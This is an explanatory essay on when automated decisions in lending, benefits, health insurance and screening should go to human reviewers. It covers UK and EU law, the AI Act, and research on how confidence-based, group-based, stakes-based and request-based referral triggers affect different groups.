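Suppose 400 loan applicants explain their missed payments by mentioning an illness, and the bank's model uses the explanations. Without Article 22B, the system would refer the 60 whose scores fall in the middle band to loan officers and decide the other 340 within minutes, approving 240 and refusing 100. If neither condition in Article 22B is met, loan officers have to decide all 400 cases, which takes them five working days. All of these applicants are then referred, compared with 15% of other applicants if the same share of them score in the middle band.

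If all 240 approvals were right and 30 of the 100 refusals were wrong, officers who reversed 40% of the wrong refusals and wrongly refused 4% of the people the model would have approved would correct 12 mistakes and make about 10 new ones. About 230 people would wait a week for a loan that the software would have given them at once. The officers might do better, because a person can work out from a note that the illness is over and the applicant is back at work, but the law requires a human decision either way.

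Much of the harm comes from applying the rule to approvals as well as refusals. An approval creates a loan contract, which is a legal effect, so it appears to need a person just as a refusal does. The same Act's separate rules for the police and other law enforcement bodies cover only decisions with an adverse effect. If the bank's rule had that limit, the software could approve the 240 immediately, and officers would review only the 100 refusals instead of deciding all 340 cases themselves. They would correct the same 12 mistakes without delaying or wrongly refusing anyone the model had approved.

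The applicants who mentioned an illness also lose the safeguards in Article 22C, which apply only to solely automated decisions. An applicant whom the software refuses can ask for a person to intervene, but someone whom an officer refuses has no right under Article 22C to a further review.

A disabled applicant might argue that the wait is unfavourable treatment arising from her disability, which the bank would have to justify under the *Equality Act 2010*. That Act excuses some conduct that other legislation requires. However, Article 22B requires human involvement but not slow review, and the bank could have put more officers on these files.

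The bank can avoid the problem by removing the box for explanations. Every applicant then gets an instant decision, but the woman's missed payments count against her with nothing to explain them. If the bank also stops recording disability, it can no longer check whether its model wrongly refuses disabled people more often than others. Article 22B doesn't require this, because it restricts decisions based on sensitive data, not all recording of it. The bank could keep the data apart from the decision and use it only for monitoring, if it has a lawful ground.

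A better design would let the software decide from ordinary data and invite explanations only from people it proposes to refuse. A person would read those explanations. Approvals would stay instant, and the illness would be considered only where it could help the applicant.

### A trigger based on ethnicity would catch everyone

Article 22B also causes a problem for protective triggers. If a bank widens its referral band for one ethnic group, the software approves some other applicants partly because it has checked their ethnicity and found they are outside the group. On a natural reading, the decisions about them are also based partly on special category data, so the bank cannot automate those either.

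An ethnicity-based trigger could therefore oblige the bank to send every applicant to a human reviewer, which would defeat the trigger's purpose. The bank could ask all applicants for explicit consent, but some would refuse, and people would have to decide their cases. The same argument applies to the EU's paragraph 4. This data protection problem would remain even if the bank solved its equality law problem, because it doesn't depend on whether the trigger is direct discrimination.

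A trigger based on sex, age or nationality avoids this difficulty because these are not on the list of special category data. The list does include health data, which generally covers disability and pregnancy, as well as sexual orientation, political opinions and trade union membership. It matches the history of discrimination poorly. Paragraph 4 would not have applied to the Dutch tax authority's use of citizenship in itself, although it could apply to a note about an applicant's asthma.

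### The case for treating sensitive data differently

The rule has good reasons behind it. An organisation that misuses information about a person's health, religion or sexuality can do them lasting harm, and people often reveal such information only because they need help. A model that gives an illness too much weight will repeat the mistake in every file that mentions one, perhaps for months before anyone notices. A human reviewer can ask what the illness means for a particular applicant and notice when a disabled person needs the process itself to change.

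The rule also discourages organisations from using sensitive data merely because they have it. A bank that has to pay an officer to read every file with a health note has a reason to ask whether its model needs health notes. Article 22B applies only when the decision uses sensitive data, so it does not require anyone to review an applicant's case merely because she has an illness.

The rule doesn't require anyone to check that the reviewer will treat her fairly. It relies on human involvement as a protection, but professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment followed a discriminatory AI as readily as a fair one.

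### What counts as meaningful human involvement

A bank cannot satisfy either version of the rule by having someone click "confirm". In guidelines from 2017, European data protection authorities said that human involvement must be more than "a token review". The UK statute treats a decision as solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". It doesn't define the phrase, but it requires organisations to consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers can make regulations on which kinds of involvement count as meaningful.

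The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, consulted on draft guidance until May 29, 2026. According to Inside Privacy, a legal blog, the draft calls for reviewers trained to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. Designing or building the system doesn't count as involvement, because that work ends before anyone has applied. But when the ICO studied recruitment tools at more than 30 employers, it found that the employers often relied on them without effective human oversight, the law firm A&O Shearman reports.

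A Dutch court applied the EU test to Uber's deactivation of four drivers' accounts after its software flagged possible fraud. As Turki recounts, the court found that Uber had not demonstrated meaningful human intervention for three of them. Nobody had heard the drivers' side, and Uber had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome. Under this approach, a bank would have to show that its officer could read the whole file and approve a loan against the model's recommendation.

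The EDPS asks for more, though in a paper that expressly offers no legal interpretation. It calls oversight meaningful when active human involvement improves the quality of decisions, and it recommends presuming that a process is automated wherever staff rely heavily on the system's recommendations. For example, police in Durham, England, used a tool from 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers had the final say on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the tool. Training may not prevent such reliance. The EDPS also cites an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists became much less accurate, however experienced they were.

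In the UK, the consequences of a weak review depend on the data. If an officer rubber-stamps a decision based on ordinary data, the decision counts as solely automated, but the bank can still make it lawfully if it provides the Article 22C safeguards. If the file includes a health note and neither exception applies, rubber-stamping makes the decision unlawful. A careful bank will therefore tell its officers to spend longer on files with sensitive data, which may improve those decisions but also delays them.

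### When the referral is itself a decision

Later human review may not remedy an automated step that has already done harm. In October 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of €824,990,000 against Uber, which has appealed. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* (2026) explains that Uber's systems had automatically suspended drivers suspected of fraud. Drivers lost their Uber income during these temporary suspensions, which the authority treated as fully automated decisions.

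In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The same reasoning could apply to a score that triggers human review. When the Dutch childcare model gave a family a high score, the benefits office withheld payment until an official had examined the file. If going without that money significantly affected the family, the referral was arguably itself an automated decision. Agencies that defend a fraud profile on the grounds that an official makes the final decision would then have to justify the selection separately. If the profile used ethnicity or health, they would also have to satisfy Article 22(4) of the GDPR.

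### Human oversight under the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include many of those used to assess creditworthiness, screen job applicants or decide who receives public benefits. The developer must design such a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to their own tendency to trust it, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

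Article 14 does not require a person to decide each case, and its general duties don't depend on whether a file contains sensitive data. A bank might comply by having trained staff monitor decisions and step in when something looks wrong. Refusals that nobody reviewed would still be solely automated under Article 22 of the GDPR, so the bank has to satisfy both laws.

The duty does not apply yet. It was due to start on August 2, 2026 for systems used in areas such as credit and recruitment. The AI part of the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, postponed the high-risk rules for these uses to December 2, 2027, according to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the rules are delayed by 12 months, to August 2, 2028.

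### Using sensitive data to find bias

A bank that wants to know whether its model underrates an ethnic group needs data on ethnicity, which data protection law restricts. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (Van Bekkum, 2024) analyses the AI Act's exception to this restriction, originally found in Article 10(5). The 2026 amendments moved the exception to a new Article 4a. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 4a AI Act*, providers of high-risk systems may "exceptionally" process special category data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that they cannot do this effectively with other data, including synthetic data.

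Strict necessity is a demanding test. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, wrote that the earlier version required organisations to keep checking whether they still needed the data. That version also set strict limits on access and reuse, and required organisations to delete the data once they had corrected the bias.

A bank probably could not use Article 4a to record each new applicant's ethnicity and send one group to its officers, even if it called this protective trigger a form of bias correction. The article refers to duties to examine and correct the data used to train, validate and test a system. The rules on limited reuse and deletion suit a study of past borrowers, but a live trigger would need every applicant's ethnicity for as long as it ran.

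Article 4a has been part of the Act since July 2026, but the duties it refers to belong to the postponed high-risk rules. A bank that wants to test its model before December 2027 would be safer with a second legal ground.

The UK makes a similar distinction in its Data Protection Act 2018. One condition in the Act lets organisations process data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation to monitor equality of opportunity or treatment. The condition does not cover processing for decisions about a particular person. A British bank can rely on it to count how often its model refuses applicants from each ethnic group, but not to choose who reads an applicant's file based on her ethnicity.

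## Do triggers based on uncertainty treat groups more evenly?

A trigger that refers cases where a model's prediction is uncertain needs no information on anyone's ethnicity, sex or nationality, so it avoids most of the legal problems of a group-based trigger. But it can send one group to reviewers far more often than another. In several experiments, the groups for which the model already performed worst also benefited least from this kind of trigger.

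### The basic rule

In its simplest form, Chow's rule sends a case to a human reviewer when the model's highest probability for any outcome is below 1 − c/e, where c is the cost of a review and e is the cost of a wrong decision. Suppose a review costs the bank £30 and a wrong decision costs it £100 on average. The threshold is then 0.70. The woman's score of 0.58 gives her a 58% chance of repaying and a 42% chance of defaulting. Both are below the threshold, so she goes to a loan officer. Approving her automatically would have an expected cost of £42, which is more than the cost of the review. The software would approve an applicant who scored 0.74 and refuse one who scored 0.25, both without review.

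The cost of a review also depends on how busy the reviewers are. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) derives a version of the rule in which the threshold depends on the backlog, because each referral can delay later cases. If a busy week raised the bank's cost of review to £45, the threshold would drop to 0.55, and the software would decide the woman's application itself.

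Both calculations assume that reviewers never make mistakes. If the officers are wrong about 10% of the cases they receive, the break-even threshold falls from 0.70 to 0.60.

Applying the same threshold to everyone does not guarantee equal referral rates. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) show in *The Margin Knows the Background* that groups are referred at the same rate at every threshold only if the model's confidence is statistically independent of group membership. A bank has no reason to expect that independence when one group has shorter credit histories than another.

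### Noisy outcomes and thin data

A score of 0.58 can mean two things, and the bank can't tell which from the score alone. The bank may have long records on thousands of similar people, of whom 58% repaid, with nothing in their files to show who would later lose a job or fall ill. Or it may have seen so few similar people that it can't tell whether 40% or 80% of them repay. Machine-learning researchers call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric and the second epistemic.

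Uncertainty from thin data is concentrated in under-represented groups because an estimate based on few people is less precise. If 75% of 10,000 past borrowers repaid, the bank can estimate the true rate to within about one percentage point. With 100 borrowers, the margin is more than eight points. A model trained on little data about a group may also apply patterns learned from everyone else, which can push the group's scores towards the middle of the range. The woman would have been approved automatically if her score had matched her own group's repayment rate. Sargeant and colleagues describe this kind of error as a correctable modelling failure rather than genuine uncertainty.

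When data are scarce, a reviewer can sometimes obtain more, for example by asking for a foreign credit record. Referral mainly adds delay if the outcome is hard to predict even with good data, since a reviewer cannot foresee whether an applicant will be made redundant next year any better than the model can.

The source of the uncertainty also affects whether a confidence threshold works. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) tested thresholds on film ratings, online shopping and hospital records. When the uncertainty came from missing data, withholding the least confident predictions almost always improved the accuracy of the rest. When people's tastes in films had changed, withholding predictions based on a count of past observations did no better than withholding them at random. A bank whose applicants have changed since it trained its model could have the same problem.

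Uneven referral can have causes other than a shortage of data. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) examines models that predict how pupils will answer maths questions and withhold about 20% of their predictions. The rate was between 19% and 22% for girls, boys and pupils who had not stated a gender. But it rose with age, from 15–18% in the younger year groups to 22–29% in the older ones, most likely because older pupils get harder questions.

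### Higher average accuracy, wider gaps

A selective classifier is a model that answers only when its confidence reaches a threshold. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues tested such models on five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020). As they raised the threshold, average accuracy on the cases the model still decided improved in every dataset.

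Leaving uncertain cases undecided often helped the worst-served groups less than others, or lowered accuracy for them. In one test, a model judged how two sentences relate, for example whether the second follows from the first. When it decided only the half of cases it was most confident about, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the worst-served group of sentence pairs and from 77% to 95% for the next-worst group. In a test on photographs of faces, grouped by hair colour and gender, accuracy for the worst-served group fell.

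Triggers based on uncertainty can miss errors because a model can be confidently wrong. Doctors often treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a model trained to detect the fluid on X-rays may learn to detect the tube instead. It may then be confident that a patient with fluid and no tube is healthy, and the trigger won't send the case for human review. These patients may also be the ones nobody has diagnosed or treated yet.

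The average can improve while one group does worse, as an invented example shows. A model makes predictions about 1,000 people in group A and 100 in group B, and the organisation refers every uncertain prediction for human review. In group A, 900 predictions are right, 120 of them uncertain, and 100 are wrong, 60 of them uncertain. In group B, 60 are right, 30 of them uncertain, and 40 are wrong, 15 of them uncertain.

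| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's accuracy with no referral | 90% | 60% | 87% |
| Referral rate | 18% | 45% | 20% |
| Model's accuracy on the cases it keeps | 95% | 55% | 93% |

Group B has the higher referral rate, yet its remaining automated decisions are less accurate than before. Jones and colleagues compare their results with a hypothetical trigger that leaves the model with the same total numbers of right and wrong decisions but selects them without regard to group. In this example, the model would be 73% accurate on the group B cases it kept under that trigger. The real classifiers did substantially worse than this comparison for the worst-served groups.

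Jones and colleagues explain the pattern with what they call the margin, which equals the model's confidence when it is right and minus its confidence when it is wrong. A threshold τ removes the cases with margins between −τ and τ. The accuracy on the remaining cases is

P(margin ≥ τ) / [P(margin ≥ τ) + P(margin ≤ −τ)].

If a group's margins form a symmetrical bell curve, raising the threshold improves accuracy for a group that the model gets right more than half the time, and reduces it for a group that the model usually gets wrong. If two groups have bell curves of the same shape but one lies further towards incorrect predictions, the worse-served group's accuracy is never higher than it would be under the hypothetical group-blind trigger.

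These accuracies don't account for reviewers' decisions on the referred cases. If reviewers decided all of them correctly in the example, the final decisions would be right for 96% of group A and 75% of group B, and the gap would narrow from 30 percentage points to 21. But the model alone would have decided 30 of the 45 cases referred from group B correctly. If reviewers decided only 27 of them correctly, the final decisions would be right for 57% of the group, a lower share than with no referral. In either case, reviewers never see the 25 members of group B about whom the model is confidently wrong.

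### Would a better measure of confidence help?

Sahoo and colleagues tested whether a different confidence measure would make referral more even, using three models that classify a picture by comparing it with written labels. One measure was the gap between the two best-matching labels, and another was the strength of the best match alone. On pictures of birds against land or water, they set each threshold so that the model would answer about 80% of cases. The group with the lowest answer rate was 13 to 22 percentage points below the overall rate when they used the gap, and 4 to 6 points below when they used the best match alone.

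The advantage did not carry over to a second set of pictures, where the second measure raised the error rate in the worst-served group by 5.4 to 6.6 points. For one model, it was no better than mixing random noise into the first measure. The groups in this study were image backgrounds, not groups of people, but a bank that tests a confidence measure on mortgages and then uses it for car loans could have the same problem.

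*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) reports that confidence thresholds also have a disparate impact on small subgroups, which most studies miss because they compare only broad groups. It proposes instead to settle uncertain cases in a small subgroup using evidence from the larger groups that contain it. This sends fewer people to review, but it could repeat the mistake in the woman's case if her subgroup repays at a different rate from the larger groups.

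Organisations can also misuse a neutral trigger. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) warns of "strategic abstention", in which an institution uses uncertainty estimates to justify deferring people it would rather not serve. It recommends that organisations report performance by sensitive attribute and document what happens to cases the model does not decide.

### Rare outcomes and lopsided queues

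Pesenti and colleagues found that referral can concentrate on whatever was rare in the training data. They tested three methods: one refers cases when the model's confidence is low, another compares the model's confidence with a prediction of human error, and the third trains the model and the referral rule together. On chest X-rays, the rarer of two classes made up 3.2% of the training images. When set to refer about 10% of all images, the three methods referred 38%, 48% and 46% of the rarer class.

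They then studied how a lopsided queue affects reviewers. Each of 226 participants sorted 150 pictures of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth. One group received equal numbers of each, another received 90% smooth galaxies, and a third received 90% non-smooth. Participants classified 72% of the smooth galaxies correctly when the queue was balanced, but only 62% when 90% of the queue was smooth. Average accuracy over all pictures was 75% with the balanced queue and about 65% with the lopsided ones. The type of queue had no statistically significant overall effect, but the drop in accuracy on the class that made up most of the queue was significant.

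Pesenti and colleagues suspect that people expect a mixture of answers. After a long run of "smooth", participants with a lopsided queue were more likely to switch wrongly to "non-smooth". Fraud investigators might make a similar mistake. In the earlier example of a benefits agency, 94% of the foreign nationals it checked had claimed correctly. An official who has cleared 30 claims in a row may start to doubt the next one without good reason.

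The classes in both experiments were outcomes (the right answer for each picture), not protected groups. A plausible inference is that a group with few members in the training data would also be referred too often, since the model would again have few examples to learn from. If cases with a rare outcome were referred too often, a group in which that outcome is more common would be too. The inference about reviewers is weaker, because a queue full of applicants from one ethnic group can still contain an even mix of good and bad loans, and because the participants were members of the public who got no feedback.

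### Prediction sets and equalised coverage

Conformal prediction measures uncertainty by giving a set of possible answers instead of one. Suppose the bank takes 99 past applicants whose records it did not use in training. For each, it calculates one minus the probability that the model gave to what happened. For the sets to include the true outcome 90% of the time, the bank sorts these numbers and takes the 90th smallest, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. If that number is 0.65, the set for a new applicant contains every outcome with a probability of at least 0.35. The woman's set therefore contains both repayment (0.58) and default (0.42), while the set for an applicant who scores 0.74 contains only repayment.

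*No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) uses this to trigger human review. The system accepts the model's answer if it is the only one in the set, and otherwise passes the case to a human expert.

The method guarantees that at least 90% of sets will contain the true outcome, a share known as coverage, provided new applicants resemble past ones. The guarantee holds on average, so coverage could be 91% for a majority that makes up nine-tenths of applicants and 81% for everyone else. Equalised coverage requires 90% for each group, and the usual way to achieve it is to do the calculation separately for each group. For the woman's group, the cut-off might rise from 0.65 to 0.75, so that sets include any outcome with a probability of at least 0.25. A member of her group who scored 0.74 would then have both outcomes in the set and go to an officer.

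Equalised coverage may also make human decisions less equal. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, recruited 600 people for three tasks. Participants guessed a person's occupation from a photograph or a short biography, or an actor's emotion from a voice recording. Some worked unaided and others saw prediction sets. In the voice task, ordinary sets raised the odds of a correct answer by 34% for women's voices and 36% for men's, while sets with equalised coverage raised them by 43% for women's and 12% for men's. Equalising coverage also increased the disparity in the other two tasks.

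Cresswell and colleagues attribute this to set size. The method has to add more answers to the sets of a group that is harder for the model so that they include the correct answer more often, while it can shorten the sets of the easier group. People choose better from a short list. In the voice task, equalising coverage increased the difference in average set size from 0.07 answers to 0.71. The researchers therefore recommend equal set sizes. Some of their estimates for individual groups were not statistically significant, but the direction was the same in all three tasks.

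*Beyond Procedure* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared more methods using language models in place of human participants. Across four tasks, methods with more equal coverage tended to produce less equal benefits, while methods with more equal set sizes produced more equal benefits. The language model results ranked the methods in the same order as the human data but were a poor guide to the size of the effect. When coverage was equalised in the voice task, one gender benefited 79% more than the other with the language model, compared with 28% more in the human data.

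How far this applies to trained reviewers depends on how they use the prediction sets. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) contrasts an expert who always recognises the right answer if the set contains it with a guesser who picks from the set at random. The expert's success depends only on whether the set contains the right answer, while the guesser's chance of success halves when the set grows from one answer to two. A radiologist is presumably closer to the expert than were the participants who saw each photograph for one second.

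A loan has only two outcomes, so a set that contains both means the model is unsure. If every set contains at least one outcome, a group's average set size is one plus its referral rate. For the bank, equal average set sizes across groups would therefore mean equal referral rates.

### When retrained models disagree

Another sign of uncertainty is that a slightly different model would have decided the case differently. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, draw many random samples from the same training data, train a model on each sample, and compare the models' decisions about each person. Their measure, self-consistency, is the probability that two of these models agree. If B₀ models refuse a person and B₁ approve, out of B in total, it equals

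1 − 2B₀B₁ / [B(B − 1)].

With 101 models, a split of 60 to 41 gives 0.51, which is close to a coin toss. At least 87 models have to agree to reach the illustrative threshold of 0.75.

On data about US criminal defendants, almost half the cases fell short of that threshold with one common type of model, and the shortfall was nearly identical across racial groups. On income data, the models disagreed more often about men than about women. Cooper and colleagues found such unequal referral uncommon across their datasets. They also found that most gaps in error rates between groups nearly disappeared once they combined many models and withheld the inconsistent decisions. On the income data, the models would have been wrong about close to 40% of the withheld cases, compared with 17% of all cases.

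*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026), however, cites earlier work in which models of similar accuracy disagreed disproportionately about people from minority groups. Both findings can be true, because Cooper and colleagues vary the training sample, while the earlier work compares different models that fit the data almost equally well. An organisation would therefore have to measure disagreement by group in its own system.

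Disagreement between models need not lead to a referral. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied more than 17,500 releases from prisons in Catalonia, where staff use a tool to rate the risk that a prisoner will reoffend. Similarly accurate models agreed with one another much more often than in the theoretical worst case. Where models disagree, Singh and Castillo propose giving the prisoner the lowest rating. This removes the arbitrariness without sending anyone to a slower process, but it will underrate the risk posed by some people who go on to reoffend.

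### How the fixes bring the group back

If the organisation in the table wanted to refer 20% of each group, instead of 45% of group B and 18% of group A, it would have to accept less confident decisions about members of B than about members of A. It would need to know each person's group before choosing a threshold, which would turn a neutral trigger into a group-based one. Calibrating prediction sets separately for each group requires the same information. In the EU and the UK, a threshold that depends on ethnicity would probably be direct discrimination unless it qualified as positive action, and a US employer that used one could breach the ban on different cutoff scores.

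Equal referral rates may not be worth this legal risk. To bring B's rate down to 20%, the organisation would have to let the model decide 25 more uncertain cases, and it gets a third of those wrong. Cooper and colleagues argue that referring groups unevenly is better than making less accurate and more arbitrary decisions about one of them. Their argument holds only if the reviewers do better than the model, as the break-even rule requires.

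Sargeant and colleagues suggest keeping the single threshold but changing what happens below it. The reviewer would still see the model's prediction, with a yellow flag marking it as uncertain. They consider this legally safer than withholding the prediction, because everyone goes through the same process. However, the flags would disproportionately affect the same groups as the referrals did, and a hurried loan officer might treat a flag as a reason to refuse the loan.

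A more promising approach is to use the protected characteristic only while training the model. Ordinary training minimises the average error, so 100 people in group B have much less influence than 1,000 in group A. Jones and colleagues tried a method called group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, which instead minimises the average error of whichever group has the highest. The finished model does not take group membership as an input, and one threshold applies to everyone. In their tests, accuracy differed much less between groups with these models. Raising the threshold then improved accuracy for the worst-served groups at roughly the rate of the hypothetical group-blind trigger, although small gaps remained on the bird pictures and the X-rays.

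Other methods also avoid using a person's group when the decision is made. Liu and colleagues advise organisations to "avoid demographic conditioning" and to calibrate prediction sets separately for clusters of similar answers, with the same cut-offs for every demographic group. This worked well in tasks with eight or more possible answers, but a loan decision has only two answers to cluster. Cooper and colleagues reduced unequal referral without any group labels by averaging many models before checking whether they agreed. Fewer cases then needed a reviewer, but the model made more mistakes on the cases that weren't referred.

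Group DRO still requires the bank to know the ethnicity of past borrowers, which data protection law may prevent it from collecting. A model can also infer a person's group from other inputs, as the skin-image system did with sex. No training method can supply information missing from the files. *Tilted Mondrian* (2026) uses information theory to explain why large prediction sets may sometimes be unavoidable. If domestic credit records contain too little information about recent immigrants, the bank can refer fewer of them without lowering its standards only if it obtains better records. It can ask for those from every applicant with a short credit history.

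## Can stakes, a person's request or random choice decide who gets human review?

An organisation can also choose cases for review without using its model's confidence. It can review the decisions that would do the most harm if they were wrong, review a decision whenever the person affected asks, or pick cases at random. It doesn't need to know anyone's ethnicity or sex to use these triggers, but each can still give some groups more or better review than others.

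### Reviewing every refusal

The most thorough trigger based on stakes is to have a human review every decision that goes against the person. The lender in the earlier example wrongly refused 600 applicants and correctly refused 2,000 others. Reviewing all 2,600 refusals, at half an hour each, would take its staff 1,300 hours, compared with 100 hours for the 200 reviews it has capacity for. If reviewers reversed 40% of the wrong refusals, they would correct 240, or about nine for every 100 files they read.

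Nobody misses a review because of their group, but reviewers may still treat groups differently. If they reversed 40% of the wrong refusals in group A and 15% in group B, the wrong-refusal rate would fall from 5% to 3% in A but only from 10% to 8.5% in B. Qualified members of B would then be almost three times as likely to be wrongly refused as qualified members of A, up from twice as likely.

The organisation also has to decide which decisions count as going against someone. Medicare Advantage insurers are private companies that run publicly funded health cover, mainly for older Americans. They fully or partly denied 4.1 million of 52.8 million requests for advance approval of treatment in 2024, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the health policy research organisation KFF. About a quarter of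 these denials were partial, as when an insurer approves 10 of 14 therapy sessions. A trigger that covered only full denials would leave out more than a million decisions.

Reviewing every denial would also produce unequal referral rates, because insurers deny some groups' claims more often. UMass Amherst's *Low-income Patients Experience Greatest Financial Burden from Health Insurance Claim Denials* (2025) describes research by health economist Michal Horný and colleagues on preventive care, such as cancer screening. Insurers were 43% more likely to deny low-income patients' claims than high-income patients', and about twice as likely to deny claims from historically marginalised racial and ethnic groups as from white patients. Here a higher referral rate would mostly help these patients, though they might wait longer for a final answer.

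Medicare Advantage has a partial version of this trigger. If a patient appeals and the insurer upholds its denial, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. Privately run Medicaid plans, which cover people on low incomes, and the marketplaces for individual insurance have no such automatic step. In 2025 the largest insurers overturned 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid and 43% in the federal marketplaces, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). The US health department's inspector general has suggested that insurers look harder at appeals when an outsider will see the denials they uphold. That is plausible, but the three markets differ in many other ways that could also explain the gap. The automatic step also starts only after somebody appeals, so most denials never reach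 it.

### Reviewing only the most serious decisions

It would cost less to review only adverse decisions above a set severity. The sum of money at stake is the easiest measure of severity, but it can favour richer people. If the bank reviewed only refused loans above £10,000, nobody would reread the file of the woman who asked for £8,000. A family that loses a £300 benefit payment may be unable to heat its home, while someone refused a £20,000 car loan may just keep their old car. Measuring the loss against the person's income would correct some of this.

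A money threshold can direct help towards richer people when it triggers second looks, but the same threshold can direct suspicion towards them when it triggers checks. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, a 2022 study of how the US tax authority (the IRS) could choose whom to audit, found that models designed to recover the most money moved audits towards people with higher incomes.

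Cost is also a poor guide to harm in health care. Denying a cheap scan that would have found a tumour does more harm than denying an expensive one that would have found nothing. The Commonwealth Fund's *How Health Insurance Coverage Denials Affect Americans*, a 2025 survey of privately insured adults, found that 41% of those whose household had been denied advance approval said the denial delayed care, and 28% said a health problem got worse. Instead of using cost, an organisation could list consequences, such as losing a home or going without treatment, and review every decision that might cause one. It would then need to know more about people's circumstances, and if those include illness, the restrictions on sensitive data may apply.

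### A risk score that assigns radiologists

A trigger can also combine severity with probability. In breast screening, a missed cancer is serious for any woman, so a clinic might give the most attention to the scans most likely to show cancer. A large Swedish trial tested this approach.

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women, screened at four sites between April 2021 and December 2022, either to this standard or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, software scored each scan from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of scans at each score. One radiologist read the scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. Before each session, a radiologist rolled a die to decide which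 group's scans to read.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main results, and *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) gives the number of readings.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
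| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists with AI support found a larger share of cancers with 44% fewer readings. The difference in cancers diagnosed between screenings could be due to chance, but the trial was designed to test whether AI support was appreciably worse on this measure, and showed that it was not.

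The improvement in detection was consistent across age groups and levels of breast density. Hall (2026) reports in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* that among women with extremely dense breasts, whose scans are harder to read, detection was 71.1% with AI and 60% without it. Detection improved for invasive cancers but not for in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue.

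The researchers did not collect data on race or ethnicity, so the trial can't show whether some ethnic groups got a second reader more often or benefited less. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* gives some reason to check, though it studied a different population, women with earlier breast surgery or markers left by a biopsy. Among women with only biopsy markers and no cancer, 53% of those with false high scores were white, compared with 65% of those with low or intermediate scores. The women with false high scores were also older.

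Differences in the images may explain some of this. In *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, race and age no longer predicted another model's false positives once the researchers adjusted for other factors, but dense tissue still did. If dense tissue is more common in one group, a trigger based on that model would still send more of that group's healthy members for a second reading.

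The Swedish trial also doesn't isolate the effect of the trigger. In the AI group, radiologists saw the software's score for every scan, and the software marked suspicious areas on scans that scored 8 to 10. Radiologists also had instructions to call back women in the top 1% of risk unless the alarm was obviously false. Some or all of the extra detection may have come from this help rather than from how the clinic allocated second readers.

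### Why the result may not carry over to benefits or hiring

At least one radiologist read every scan, so the trigger determined whether a second would read it, whereas a bank's trigger often determines whether any human reviews a case at all. The radiologists were also specialists. Twelve of the 16 read at least 5,000 scans a year, and only those with more than two years' experience could read a scan alone.

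Doctors looking for cancer can find out whether they were right, because biopsies confirm the cancers they detect and later diagnoses reveal many they missed. A benefits office rarely learns that it refused somebody who was entitled to the money, and an employer never sees how a rejected applicant would have done the job. Their records mostly show what earlier staff decided, so a risk score trained on those records can repeat the staff's suspicions.

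The woman and the clinic also both want to find any cancer early. A false alarm causes worry and further tests, but false alarms did not rise significantly in the trial. But a claimant gains nothing from a second fraud investigator who can only find reasons to stop a payment. Organisations could still copy the trial's method by randomly assigning people to different triggers and counting the errors found and missed under each one.

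### Review on request

EU and UK data protection law gives people a right to human intervention after some automated decisions, so in those cases a request triggers the review. Reviewing on request takes little reviewer time, because most people don't ask. In Medicare Advantage in 2024, patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of denials, and insurers at least partly overturned 80.7% of the denials they reconsidered. *Health Insurance Claim Denials* (Horný and Hoagland, 2026) reports that in the individual insurance market in 2023, people appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims, and insurers upheld 56% of the denials appealed.

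Because four in five appealed Medicare Advantage denials were reversed, it is unlikely that all the patients who didn't appeal had weak cases. That doesn't mean four in five unappealed denials were also wrong, since people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case, and KFF notes that some first requests may only have lacked a document.

About half the people in the Commonwealth Fund survey who had a denial said they appealed. That is a far higher share than in insurers' figures, probably because people remember the denials that mattered to them. Those who did not appeal often thought it would make no difference, doubted they had the right, or did not know whom to contact. Of those who challenged a refusal of advance approval and had received an answer, nearly 80% had waited at least two weeks.

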